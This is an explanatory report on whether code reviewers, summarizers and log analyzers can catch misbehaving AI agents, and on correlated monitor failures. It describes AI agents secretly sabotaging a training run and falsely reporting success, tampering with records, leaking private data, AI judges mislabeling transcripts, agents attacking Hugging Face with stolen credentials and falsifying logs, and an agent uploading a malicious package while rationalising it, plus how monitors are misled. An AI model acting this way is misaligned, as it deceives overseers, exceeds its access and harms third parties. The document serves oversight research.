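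A direct question can also expose something an agent has deliberately hidden. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which AI agents faced conflicts at work. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment and secretly replaced its key data with zeros, so the training run finished but had almost no effect. Gemini then reported that the run had succeeded. When the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved data and whether the report left out any local changes, Gemini admitted what it had done. It later explained that the questions "left me no room to lie by omission". An ordinary summarizer usually has much less reason to hide anything.

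### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both want their models to speak up about misbehavior by AI systems. In its January 2026 constitution, which describes how it wants Claude to behave, Anthropic asks Claude to report rogue behavior by itself or other AIs to the people it answers to, even if they haven't asked. Lynch and colleagues quote the constitution's advice to "raise concerns before undertaking a task" that Claude finds objectionable. Claude may also decline to continue.

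OpenAI updated its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI asks the model in a new section to support human oversight and correction, make its actions easy to follow, and flag any evidence of misalignment or compromised oversight. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. A summarizer told only to be brief is in such a situation when it comes across a forbidden deletion.

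Neither company asks its models to contact the police or a journalist. Lynch and colleagues quote a version of the Model Spec from before the October update, which instructed models not to act as "an enforcer of laws or morality (e.g., whistleblowing, vigilantism)". Mowshowitz considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. These rules clearly allow an AI code reviewer to tell its user about a deleted test, but not to email the company's customers about it.

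The rules are statements of intent, and a tool may run on a model whose developer has no such rules. According to Lynch and colleagues, for example, Google has not published a comparable document for Gemini. A company that deploys a tool can also unintentionally discourage reporting with an instruction such as "list bugs only".

### What models do when they find wrongdoing

Lynch and colleagues also tested what an agent does when it finds evidence of fraud during a task. The agent works on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who is closing his company. Marcus asks it to tell investors that they will share a final payout of $180,000. The company's files include a record of a $35,000 transfer to his personal account and a lawyer's instruction not to send the notice until she approves the figure.

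In one run, GPT-5.5 sent notices to 11 investors before it opened these files. It then read the files, but left the transfer out of a draft reply to an investor who had questioned the figure. At Marcus's request, it also removed the transfer from the company's list of assets. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes. The table shows how often five of the models created or changed a company record in a way that could hide evidence against Marcus.

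| Model | Runs with record tampering, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 |

In another run of the same scenario, GPT-5.5 went to the opposite extreme. It sent the lawyer facts from Marcus's files. After Marcus told it to stop taking actions, it warned investors not to rely on the notice. Lynch and colleagues consider this a failure too, because the agent acted irreversibly on private information and could have been wrong about its user. They say it should have refused to help any further.

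This is only indirect evidence about whether models report other AI systems, since the wrongdoer was the agent's human user. The team was searching for failures, so the rates don't estimate how often they occur in everyday use. But the same model hid the evidence in one run and leaked it in another, so a company can't assume that a model that recognizes wrongdoing will report it sensibly.

A second experiment tested more directly whether a model accurately reports what another model did. Lynch and colleagues gave AI judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 openly refused an instruction. Some instructions involved experiments designed to distress AI models, and others surveillance of citizens. The judges had to say whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct answer was always no. In the standard version, the judges were also told that the correct label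 would be used to train future models not to behave this way. Each judge answered 90 times per version.

| Version of the task | Wrong labels, Claude Mythos Preview | Wrong labels, Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86% | 74% |
| The wrong label would discourage refusals instead | 17% | 3% |
| Standard, with a stricter definition of compliance | 7% | 7% |
| Standard, with an option to decline | 4% | 17% |

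The transcripts and the correct answer stayed the same, so the stated consequence of the label influenced the answers. In some of the recorded reasoning, the judge acknowledged that the model had refused but reported the wrong label to protect behavior it approved of.

Judges that gave fewer wrong labels did not always give more correct ones. Under the stricter definition, Mythos Preview gave no valid label 76% of the time, mostly because it refused, and gave the correct label only about 18% of the time. Opus 4.8 was correct 92% of the time. When the judges had an explicit option to decline, the Claude models mostly declined, and none of them gave the correct label. Declining is still useful if it prompts a person to read the transcript.

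An open refusal to help with mass surveillance is very different from secretly deleting a database. Most code reviewers are also never told that their comments will be used to train a model, but Mythos Preview still gave the wrong label 28% of the time when the judges received no statement about consequences. In the cases Lynch and colleagues inspected, the judges usually reinterpreted the question, for example by treating a refusal as obedience to some higher rule. GPT-5.6 Sol similarly excused the agent that opened a malicious pull request during the attack on Hugging Face.

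Judges from other developers made far fewer errors in the standard version, with error rates from 1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 14% for Kimi K2.6. But the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models were likely to approve of, so the other models might be just as biased about different behavior.

### Agents as witnesses to the Hugging Face attack

About 1,200 agents took part in the unauthorized message board, where agents planned the attack on Hugging Face. Any of them could have tried to tell a human. METR had a language model search all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered or attempted this. The search produced ten hits, of which METR counts between three and six as real examples. That is fewer than one transcript in 200, and none of those agents followed through.

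The search may have missed some cases, as METR's search for falsified transcript entries did. But even if it missed nine out of ten, no more than 60 agents, or under 5%, considered telling a human.

Failing to recognize the problem was not the main reason the agents stayed silent. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR found strong evidence that agents often knew they or others were doing something unintended. One wrote that its user had authorized it to attack only the target server, not Hugging Face. Another wrote that the exploit was out of scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

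An analysis agent identified three main reasons why the few agents that considered alerting a human did not do so:

- Some thought it wasn't their job. One wondered whether to report exposed credentials and decided that this was not its task.
- Some saw no way to do it. "We can notify? No user", one of them reasoned. METR says such agents did not look for a way to report.
- Some told the message board instead. One agent saw a private key in some logs and called on the other agents for urgent containment, although one of them had presumably exposed the key.

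METR describes one agent that declined to join the attack. It came across a Hugging Face account, inferred that another agent probably controlled it, and concluded that this agent had uploaded malicious datasets, perhaps to gain access to hidden transcripts. It judged this to be malicious and decided to stay away. Refusing was much better than joining in, but METR found no agent that tried to alert a human, so even this clear refusal gave people no warning during the attack.

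Another agent had a stolen key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided that using the key would be unethical, but kept using other stolen credentials.

The agents sometimes restrained each other. One found email credentials in a computing environment that the group had broken into, and considered writing to a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset. It asked the board to approve or veto the idea. An agent called 38148c vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the first agent obeyed. 38148c objected even though an agent of that name had found the Hugging Face credentials and worked out how to upload malicious datasets.

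The veto worked partly because the agents had conventions for objecting, with labels such as HOLD, VETO and STOP, and usually knew where to send their objections. They had no similar convention for reaching a human. The agent with the email credentials could have contacted people, but doing so would have been a further misuse of stolen access. This suggests that an approved way to report might have helped, though an agent that wants the attack to succeed has a reason not to use it.

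These agents were participants, and many had been given impossible tasks and hoped to benefit from the cheating. A code reviewer has no such stake, so the low rate does not estimate how often reviewers would speak up. But it is strong evidence against assuming that an agent will speak up just because many can see the problem.

### How a remark gets lost

Suppose the summarizer mentions the deletion: "Sped up the page, removed the customer table, all tests pass." The developer notices, restores the table from a backup and moves on, so the company learns nothing about its agent. There are several reasons the information may go no further.

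The developer is responsible for the web page, the security team for intruders, and the agent's vendor for the agent in general. Unless someone is assigned to follow up on agents' conduct, each of them can reasonably assume that it is someone else's job.

The remark also has no suitable severity label, because code reviewers usually rank findings by how much they could harm the product. A scale for conduct would use different criteria, such as whether the agent broke a clear rule, whether it hid the violation, and what access it had.

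Finally, the developer may not know where to send the information. If the company has a safety team and the developer knows its address, emailing a report takes a few minutes. Otherwise, the developer tells a few colleagues and the incident goes unreported. If the same agent ignores instructions in fifty teams, each team may see only one odd event, so nobody notices the pattern.

Larger companies with specialist staff have this problem too. At OpenAI, a team saw an agent use a message board in May. Responders traced an alert to such activity on June 27 but let the run continue. Several OpenAI researchers later told METR that the models involved had tended to improvise unauthorized message boards since at least May. METR does not say how many of them knew this before the attack.

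A finding can also stay inside the company. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German software developers' site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. A day after the researchers published their report, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

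Later that month, OpenAI set up a formal internal process for such cases. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on September 16, describes how the company tracks, investigates and discloses misalignment, and came with six reports about behavior from the previous six months. A company that only uses an AI code reviewer can have a much simpler process, such as a shared mailbox and a named person who reads it every week.

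### Adding a reporting line to ordinary tools

A company could also add a line to the instructions of its code reviewers, summarizers and log analyzers. For example:

*If the record shows an AI agent acting against an explicit instruction, say so in a separate section at the top. Quote the evidence. Count the action even if it seems justified. If you can't tell, say that.*

The main advantages of a separate section for violations are that it takes little effort to add and makes reporting part of the tool's job, which directly addresses the "not my task" problem. It also keeps bug reports from crowding out violations. If the section is compulsory, the tool has to write "none found" when it sees nothing. The company can then distinguish a tool that missed a violation from one that saw it but had nowhere to report it. It can plant a few known violations and count how many the tool reports.

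The sentence about actions that seem justified is there because of the experiment with AI judges. Some of those judges were wrong most of the time, even though they were asked directly about another model's conduct. A stricter definition reduced the errors substantially, so the wording of the line may matter as much as its presence. But the line can't make a tool recognize something it doesn't understand, or supply evidence missing from the record.

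The most obvious drawback is false alarms, which could outnumber real reports. The new section may also distract developers from the bugs they use the tool to find.

Privacy is a serious concern because an agent's transcript can contain passwords, customer records and personal files. A tool that quotes its evidence copies some of this data into its report, and if the report goes to a central safety team, its members may see data they have no right to see. A vague instruction to "report wrongdoing" could also encourage a model to send private information outside the company, as GPT-5.5 did in the fraud scenario. The reporting line should therefore specify exactly who may receive the report and rule out everyone else.

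A false report can also harm a person. The tool may not know that the developer approved the deletion in a meeting or a private message. Because Copilot's commits name whoever assigned the task, an accusation against the agent can easily become an accusation against that employee. If managers use the reports to judge staff, developers will have good reason to turn the feature off.

Agents might also try to evade the tool. During the Hugging Face attack, agents wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts, so they developed ways to falsify the entries. An agent that knows a summarizer reports violations might do something similar. Keeping the reporting line out of the agent's reach should help, though a capable agent may guess that it exists.

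For most companies, the best starting point is probably to send reports only to the person who already receives the tool's output. That person can already see the record and often knows what the agent was allowed to do, which limits the harm from a false alarm. But some users don't mind the misbehavior. One user in Transluce's study kept giving more work to an agent that overrode merge restrictions. A company could therefore list a few serious acts, such as disabling logs or using credentials nobody had granted, and also send a copy of any report about them to a named safety contact. Keeping the list short reduces the burden, but new kinds of misbehavior won't be on it, and those would still depend on the user passing the report on.

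## When several tools miss the same thing

Three tools that tend to miss the same cases provide much less assurance than three whose errors are independent. A company may overlook this when a code reviewer, a summarizer and a log analyzer all report nothing unusual about an agent. Two tools' failures are correlated when they miss the same case more often than they would if their errors were independent. The earlier example of twenty tools treated each stage as either completely shared or completely independent, but most real pairs of tools fall somewhere in between.

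### How much a second tool adds

Suppose one tool misses a share *a* of the real cases of misbehavior and another misses a share *b*. The chance that both miss the same case is:

chance that both miss = ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

The term ab is the chance that both tools miss if their errors are independent. The correlation, r, is 0 if their misses are unrelated and rises as they coincide more often. The square root is the product of the two standard deviations, which measure how much each tool's results vary from case to case.

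If a weaker tool misses 40% of cases, a stronger one misses 10%, and their misses are independent, both miss 4% of cases (0.4 × 0.1). A correlation of 0.3 between their misses adds 0.3 × √(0.4 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 4.4 percentage points, so both miss about 8.4%. The stronger tool alone misses 10%, so adding the weaker one barely helps. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases, of which the stronger tool misses 100.

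| Correlation | Cases that both tools miss | Cases that only the weaker tool catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 55 | 45 |
| 0.2 | 69 | 31 |
| 0.3 | 84 | 16 |
| 0.41 | 100 | 0 |

The tools can't both miss more than 10% of cases, because the stronger tool misses only 10%. With these miss rates, that limits the correlation between their misses to about 0.41.

The weaker tool catches 600 of the 1,000 cases in every row, so its recall doesn't show how much it adds. To find out, a company has to plant known cases and run both tools on them.

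The same correlation is less harmful when the tools are equally good. If two tools each miss 10% of cases and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, only 3.7% of cases are missed by both. The correlation can also be negative, if each tool is good at what the other is bad at.

Correlation also makes two clean reports less reassuring. Suppose agents misbehave in 4% of sessions and neither tool ever raises a false alarm. After a clean report from the stronger tool, the chance that the agent misbehaved is about 1 in 240. A second clean report, from the weaker tool, lowers that chance to about 1 in 600 if the tools are independent, but only to about 1 in 290 if the correlation is 0.3.

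Tools that have nothing in common can still have correlated misses, because some misbehavior is harder to notice. Suppose half of all cases are obvious and half are subtle. The weaker tool misses 10% of the obvious cases and 70% of the subtle ones, and the stronger tool misses 2% and 18%, so their overall miss rates are 40% and 10%. Even if their errors are independent within each group, 6.4% of all cases escape both tools, compared with 4% if their errors were independent across all cases.

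### Models that make the same mistakes

Two AI tools from different vendors may run on the same model, or on models trained on much the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. On another set, which covered more models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

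Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not the correlation in the formula. A tool that looks for misbehavior either flags a case or doesn't, so two tools that miss a case always make the same mistake. The relevant measure is how often both tools miss the same cases.

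Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this kind of overlap. Nine models from seven developers read pairs of sentences and judged whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The answer that most of 100 people had given counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, and it was 0.35 and 0.33 on two similar sets of questions. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent judges:

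equivalent independent judges = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to only 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions in the main set. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such question. Kohli used disagreement among people to measure how hard the questions were, and found that difficulty explained at most about a third of the panels' shortfall.

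A majority vote among the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than the best single model, at 71.8%. But a vote is an unfair test of using several tools as incidental channels, since a single correct warning may be enough. Each model was wrong on between 28% and 36% of the questions, and all nine were wrong on only 5%. Adding models greatly reduced the chance that all of them would be wrong, though far less than it would have if their errors had been independent.

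*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, yet at least one model was right on 98.4%. It is hard to know which model to believe. With 15 tools, a developer who gets one warning and 14 clean reports may well believe the 14, but following up every warning would mean dealing with the false alarms of all 15.

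Models' mistakes may also become more alike as the models improve. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured the similarity of models' mistakes, adjusting for accuracy because two models that are each right 90% of the time agree on most questions even if their errors are unrelated. They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. But more capable models also make fewer mistakes, which can matter more. For example, if two tools each miss 40% of cases and their misses have a correlation of 0.2, both tools miss about 21% of cases. If each misses 10% and the correlation is 0.5, both miss only 5.5%.

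Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. A version of Alibaba's Qwen marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of those from a version of Meta's Llama, although the Llama model was more accurate on the same questions in multiple-choice form. All nine judges favored similar models even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. An AI code reviewer might also be lenient with code from a similar model, though this experiment tested only answers to questions.

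Later work disagrees about how large such favoritism is. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges from all four model families it tested preferred answers from their own family, even though no judge scored its own answers. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes models' preference for their own work as real but small, varied and largely a matter of style. It detected no such preference in its own data, but those data cover only one pair of vendors and can't rule out the family effects of 3 to 12 percentage points that other studies have measured.

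*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that AI monitors judged the same action more leniently when the conversation implied that they had taken it themselves. The effect was largest for incorrect code and harmful computer use. If a company asks a coding agent to check its own work in the same session, the review is therefore likely to be more lenient than one done in a new session, even if the same model does both.

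Tools of different types may not be independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialized grading models made correlated errors, but could not determine from its data whether the cause was similar training, unstated grading conventions or disagreement among the human graders. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) studied 24 AI monitors that looked for sabotage in code and found that combining models of different origins did not measurably improve detection.

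Comparing two tools' reports may not expose an error they share. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that if models consistently make the same mistake, their answers won't contradict each other. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the answers with something else, such as a planted case or their own reading of the transcript.

### When an agent's explanation misleads its readers

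Two quite different models can make the same mistake if both rely on the agent's own explanation of its actions. In its assessment of four security incidents, Anthropic describes a case in which an agent's explanation misled both an AI monitor and the company's staff.

Claude Mythos 5 was working on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent must break into a target and retrieve a secret. Its instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Over many hours, the model managed to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of them to get into a security company's live database.

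The model repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought that the setting was simulated. At one point it wrote that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet" and that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be wrong. One step later, it concluded it was probably in a simulation after all.

Afterwards, Anthropic ran this transcript through one of its new offline monitors, which uses Claude Opus 4.8. When the transcript included the model's reasoning, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted that the setting was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the user's instructions, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of them.

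People made much the same mistake. Anthropic's first public account, on July 30, described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed their targets were part of a simulation. More than a month later, Anthropic wrote that it had been too confident in this account, which relied only on the models' statements about their beliefs.

By then the company had tested how the model responded to clearer evidence that a system was real. When the model was about to commit to the upload, it acknowledged that its target might be real in about 11% of runs without the clearer evidence and about 88% with it. But it went ahead about 45% of the time either way, so what it wrote about its surroundings was a poor guide to what it would do. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the live internet stopped it from uploading the package to the real PyPI.

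Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, produced a similar effect in a controlled experiment. They trained a small Llama model toward behaviors such as complying with harmful requests, then gave it written principles that required the opposite. As training went on, the model increasingly generated reasons why its conduct satisfied the principles. In one case it wrote that a racist essay would benefit society by angering people and so raising awareness.

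The researchers used the original version of the same Llama model as a monitor. In a growing number of cases, it correctly reported a violation when shown only the principles and the answer, but approved the same answer when also shown the reasoning. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, made this error in at most two of 60 cases.

A stronger monitor therefore helps, but the monitor in the Mythos 5 case was much more capable than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and still accepted the explanation. This may be because the transcript was more difficult and ambiguous. Howe and Carroll also doubt that a company can solve the problem by having a cheap monitor pass suspicious cases to a better one, because a monitor that accepts the explanation won't pass the case on.

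### Whether to withhold the reasoning

It might help to have some tools read an agent's actions without its reasoning. To test whether Mythos 5 could recognize the evidence, Anthropic showed fresh instances of the model individual tool outputs from the incident, without the rest of the transcript. These instances classified 79% of the outputs as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly done so in only three cases, or about 1%. In a similar test, an internal research model that had broken into another company's system during a different exercise did so for 66% of outputs without context, compared with 31% during the run.

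The gap is partly due to the method, because the researchers asked the fresh instances a direct question, while the original model was doing other work and often didn't address that question. A reader that called nearly everything real would also do well on this test, so a company would have to test the reader on simulated systems too. Still, the model was the same in both conditions, and the context made a large difference. Another reader of the full transcript would have had the same context.

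Withholding the reasoning can also hide the best evidence. The offline monitor would have caught the internal research model, but probably only because the model noticed the harm it was causing and described it. The monitor did not flag the instructions, tool calls or results in that transcript. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave models misleading hints and examined cases where their reasoning acknowledged a hint's influence. A monitor that read only the final answers would have missed 55.4% of these cases.

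A company could therefore use two readers, one with the reasoning and one without. Such a pair would have flagged all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. If a run looks harmful without the reasoning but acceptable with it, a person should check whether the explanation is true, because the verdict depends entirely on that.

The drawback is more false alarms. The 50% figure comes from a run that did real harm. In a genuine simulation, where the explanation is correct, a monitor without access to that explanation might flag just as many actions.

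Differently designed tools can make up for each other's misses, as another of Anthropic's tests shows. Besides the offline monitor, the company tried a classifier that checks Claude Code's actions before they run.

| Model in the incident | Offline monitor that reads the reasoning | Classifier that checks actions in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Missed (about 1% of actions flagged) | Caught (66% of actions blocked) |
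| Internal research model | Caught | Mostly missed (7% blocked) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Caught (about 50% flagged during the attack) | Caught (55% blocked) |

Each tool missed a different incident. The classifier probably did badly on the internal research model because that run resembled an ordinary hacking exercise, which the classifier's instructions permitted. Three incidents are too few to calculate a correlation, and these tools were built to stop harmful actions. But the table shows why recall alone is a poor basis for choosing a second tool. The classifier would be worth adding to the offline monitor even if it caught fewer incidents overall.

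Code reviewers and log analyzers typically don't see the agent's reasoning, so they would miss hundreds of remarks about a simulated internet. The agent's description of a change can still mislead a code reviewer. A summarizer that reads the whole transcript is in the same position as the offline monitor or METR's analysis agents, which often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying.

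### Gaps and errors in a shared record

Readers with different models and different instructions still fail together if the record they share is wrong. Suppose 5% of misbehavior leaves no trace in a certain log. If every tool reads only that log, the chance that all of them miss a case is:

chance that all miss = 5% + 95% × (chance that all miss a case that left a trace)

Better or additional tools can reduce only the second part. Even a thousand perfect readers would miss 5% of cases.

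Anthropic had a related problem when it searched for incidents in July. It had AI agents look for evaluations in which Claude might have reached the internet, then scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts. The agents had overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, so nothing that read the collection could have found it. Staff discovered the missing set in August while assembling transcripts for METR.

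The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage selected 9.2 million that showed simple signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. Claude was reviewing the work of other Claude models, so it might have accepted some of the same excuses as the offline monitor. But it found the Mythos 5 incident, which is some evidence that it was harder to mislead than the monitor.

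A record can also be false. METR found altered entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined from the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected "the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Both statements could be true if those logs differ from the transcripts METR received, or if OpenAI did not observe every attempt. If two summarizers read an altered transcript and repeat the same false entry, a reader could mistake their agreement for confirmation.

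An accurate record can omit the consequences of an action. Anthropic suggests that its offline monitor depended on the internal research model's own remarks because the transcript alone may not have made clear that harm had occurred. The owner of the affected system would have had better evidence in its logs. So a company that already has two tools reading transcripts may gain more from one that reads network or billing records than from a third transcript reader, even if the new tool is less capable.

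### How training can create shared blind spots

Training can change the miss rates and the correlation, which we have treated as fixed so far. This is because training makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, including misbehavior that the check failed to notice.

OpenAI gives an example from the training of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack. An agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got access to the original anyway and copied it exactly, and the automatic check rewarded the result. When the company reviewed its training records, it found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident.

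The same could happen when the check is an AI reviewer. If the reviewer approves work that only looks right, training will favor work that looks right to that reviewer, and similar reviewers will probably approve it too. Using several reviewers during training only partly solves this. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that averaging several evaluators' scores reduces the errors particular to each one, but not the errors they share. An agent trained against such a group would gain less from exploiting any one reviewer's quirks, so its main way to get an undeserved reward would be to exploit the weaknesses the reviewers share.

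Evidence suggests that training can make an agent's reasoning less useful to a monitor. Howe and Carroll cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that penalizing a model for what it writes in its reasoning can teach it to obscure the reasoning instead of giving up the bad behavior. In Howe and Carroll's own experiment, the model's reasoning became better at misleading the monitor even though the monitor played no part in training, which shows that a model can become more persuasive without being rewarded for persuasion.

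Training does not always have this effect. Anthropic found that mild forms of biased reasoning, in which a model talks itself out of following a rule, did not become more common during the training of five recent models. For Mythos 5, the rate fell from 3.4% of training episodes to 2.0%. Training on more tasks that taught the model to respect limits also reduced severe biased reasoning in later tests. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that makes a model's reasoning more informative about what it will do. The method improved monitors' predictions on three safety benchmarks.

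### Readers the agent does not expect

An agent that adjusts its behavior to the readers it expects may leave evidence that an unexpected reader can find. Some findings suggest that models do consider their likely readers. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 at various points in its transcript whether it might be causing real harm, the model acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, compared with 27% when the question was presented as a private note that operators would not read. Anthropic also sorted the biased reasoning from this model's training into types, and the most common, at 42%, was the argument that the tests would not check something.

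The Hugging Face attack was a real incident in which the agents wanted to falsify their transcripts to fool an automatic scorer. METR found that they did not seem interested in changing their chain of thought, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. METR's researchers are not sure why. One possibility is that OpenAI tries to avoid training on the chain of thought, so the agents had never learned to worry about a scorer reading it. Another is that the agents had picked up an idea of how such scorers work from the benchmark's research paper or general knowledge.

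OpenAI similarly found little evidence that the agents had tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to automatic graders. Investigators later learned a lot from the reasoning the agents had left unaltered.

None of these findings directly tests an incidental tool. That a log analyzer or summarizer keeps more of its value because agents have not trained against it is a reasonable conjecture. It is weaker for code reviewers, which are so common that a capable agent working on a pull request may well expect one. Being unexpected also removes only one cause of shared failure. The monitor in Howe and Carroll's experiment was also unexpected, but it ran on the model from which the agent had been trained, and it accepted the agent's reasoning.

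If the conjecture is right, a company could lose the benefit by using a tool's reports as a training signal. Suppose a summarizer reveals that an agent has been skipping tests. The company could penalize the agent whenever the summarizer mentions a skipped test, but that might teach the agent either to stop skipping tests or to describe its work so that the summarizer misses the skipped tests. It is safer to fix the training task that rewarded skipping tests, because this removes the reason for the behavior without rewarding the agent for a clean summary. The company could also keep at least one tool out of training and compare its findings with those of the tools it trains against. If the tools used in training report fewer problems each month while the held-out tool reports as many as before, the agent may have learned to avoid being flagged by the other tools without behaving better.

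## How incidental tools compare with purpose-built monitors

A company that could have only one AI tool read its agents' sessions would usually do best with a purpose-built monitor, if only because it could find out how well the monitor works. Researchers have tested monitors on labeled transcripts, and developers have rerun them on records of real incidents. No published study appears to measure how often ordinary code reviewers, summarizers or log analyzers notice misbehavior by AI agents or raise false alarms about it.

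| | Incidental tools | Purpose-built monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Whatever the tool's main job covers | Whatever the company connects, which has left out important evaluations |
| Recall | No measurement | From about a third to nearly all, depending on the test |
| False alarms | No measurement | Adjustable, and often set at 5% in tests |
| Extra cost | Close to zero | From a fraction of a cent per session to about a fifth of the agents' own computing |
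| Known error rates | Only for the main job, such as finding bugs | Some, mostly from synthetic cases |
| Independence from the agent's model | Accidental | A design choice, though developers often use their own models |
| Speed | Whenever the main job runs | Before each action, or hours to months later |

The missing measurements don't show that incidental tools are poor detectors, but they do make any figure for their recall a guess.

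### Results on labeled transcripts

To test a monitor, researchers need transcripts in which somebody has already established what the agent did. METR (2025) published a collection of these, called MALT, after it began using AI monitors on its own evaluations without a good way to check the monitors. MALT contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them, and METR's results for monitors come from those.

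In 103 runs, agents reward hacked without being told to. MALT also covers sandbagging, in which an agent hides its abilities by doing worse than it could. METR looked for natural sandbagging and found none, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform or sabotage its work, which produced 1,505 runs. A second model then removed any mention of these instructions from the agent's reasoning.

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated METR's test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest models caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to label the logs, much as commercial models had refused to analyze Hugging Face's evidence.

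In one of the cases they caught, an agent running on OpenAI's o3 had to build a system for solving programming problems. The agent found that it shared a software library with the program that would grade it, and edited the library so that every answer would count as correct. It explained this plan in its reasoning, and every model that read the log identified the cheating.

Recall in everyday use is probably lower. METR found its natural examples partly by checking odd scores and searching for words such as "cheating" and "hack", so MALT probably contains too few agents that cheated quietly and got a plausible score. The sandbagging cases were synthetic, and METR warns that they are often obvious. It considers a strong result on MALT neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting real risks. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehavior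 is, but not yet good enough when a company has to catch nearly every case.

A monitor also loses accuracy when it can't read the agent's reasoning. *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a collection of 3,632 runs in which agents exploited flaws in their tasks, includes a test of this with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The table shows how many of the exploits the judge caught at a 5% false-positive rate.

| What the judge read | Exploits caught |
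|---|---|
| The full transcript | 82% |
| The transcript, with mentions of hacking edited out of the reasoning | 62% |
| Only the tool calls and their results | 44% |

The honest runs have the same average score in all three comparisons, so their commentary apparently remained even when it was removed from the exploits, which makes the comparison somewhat uneven. METR's results also differ. In MALT, hiding the reasoning had little effect on the detection of reward hacking but a large effect on the detection of sandbagging. METR suggests that reward hacking tends to be visible in an agent's code, whereas sandbagging may not appear in the output at all.

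Code reviewers and log analyzers usually work without the agent's reasoning. Without the agent's commentary, the judge in *Terminal Wrench* missed more than half of the exploits, even though it could read every command and had instructions to look for suspicious behavior. A code reviewer that has instructions to find bugs and reads only the finished change would probably miss more.

### One command among hundreds

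*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test called HackBench, which uses long transcripts of agents that run machine learning experiments and try to improve a score. In one type of hack, the agent is supposed to make a language model respond faster, but it returns dummy text whenever it detects a speed test.

A monitor has to read the whole transcript and name the exact commands that make up the hack. The median transcript contains 264 commands, one of which is part of the hack. The table shows results for four of the eight models that Li and colleagues tested, averaged over the transcripts.

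| Model | Hacking commands found | Flagged commands that were hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 73% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55% | 59% |
| GLM-5.2 | 33% | 37% |

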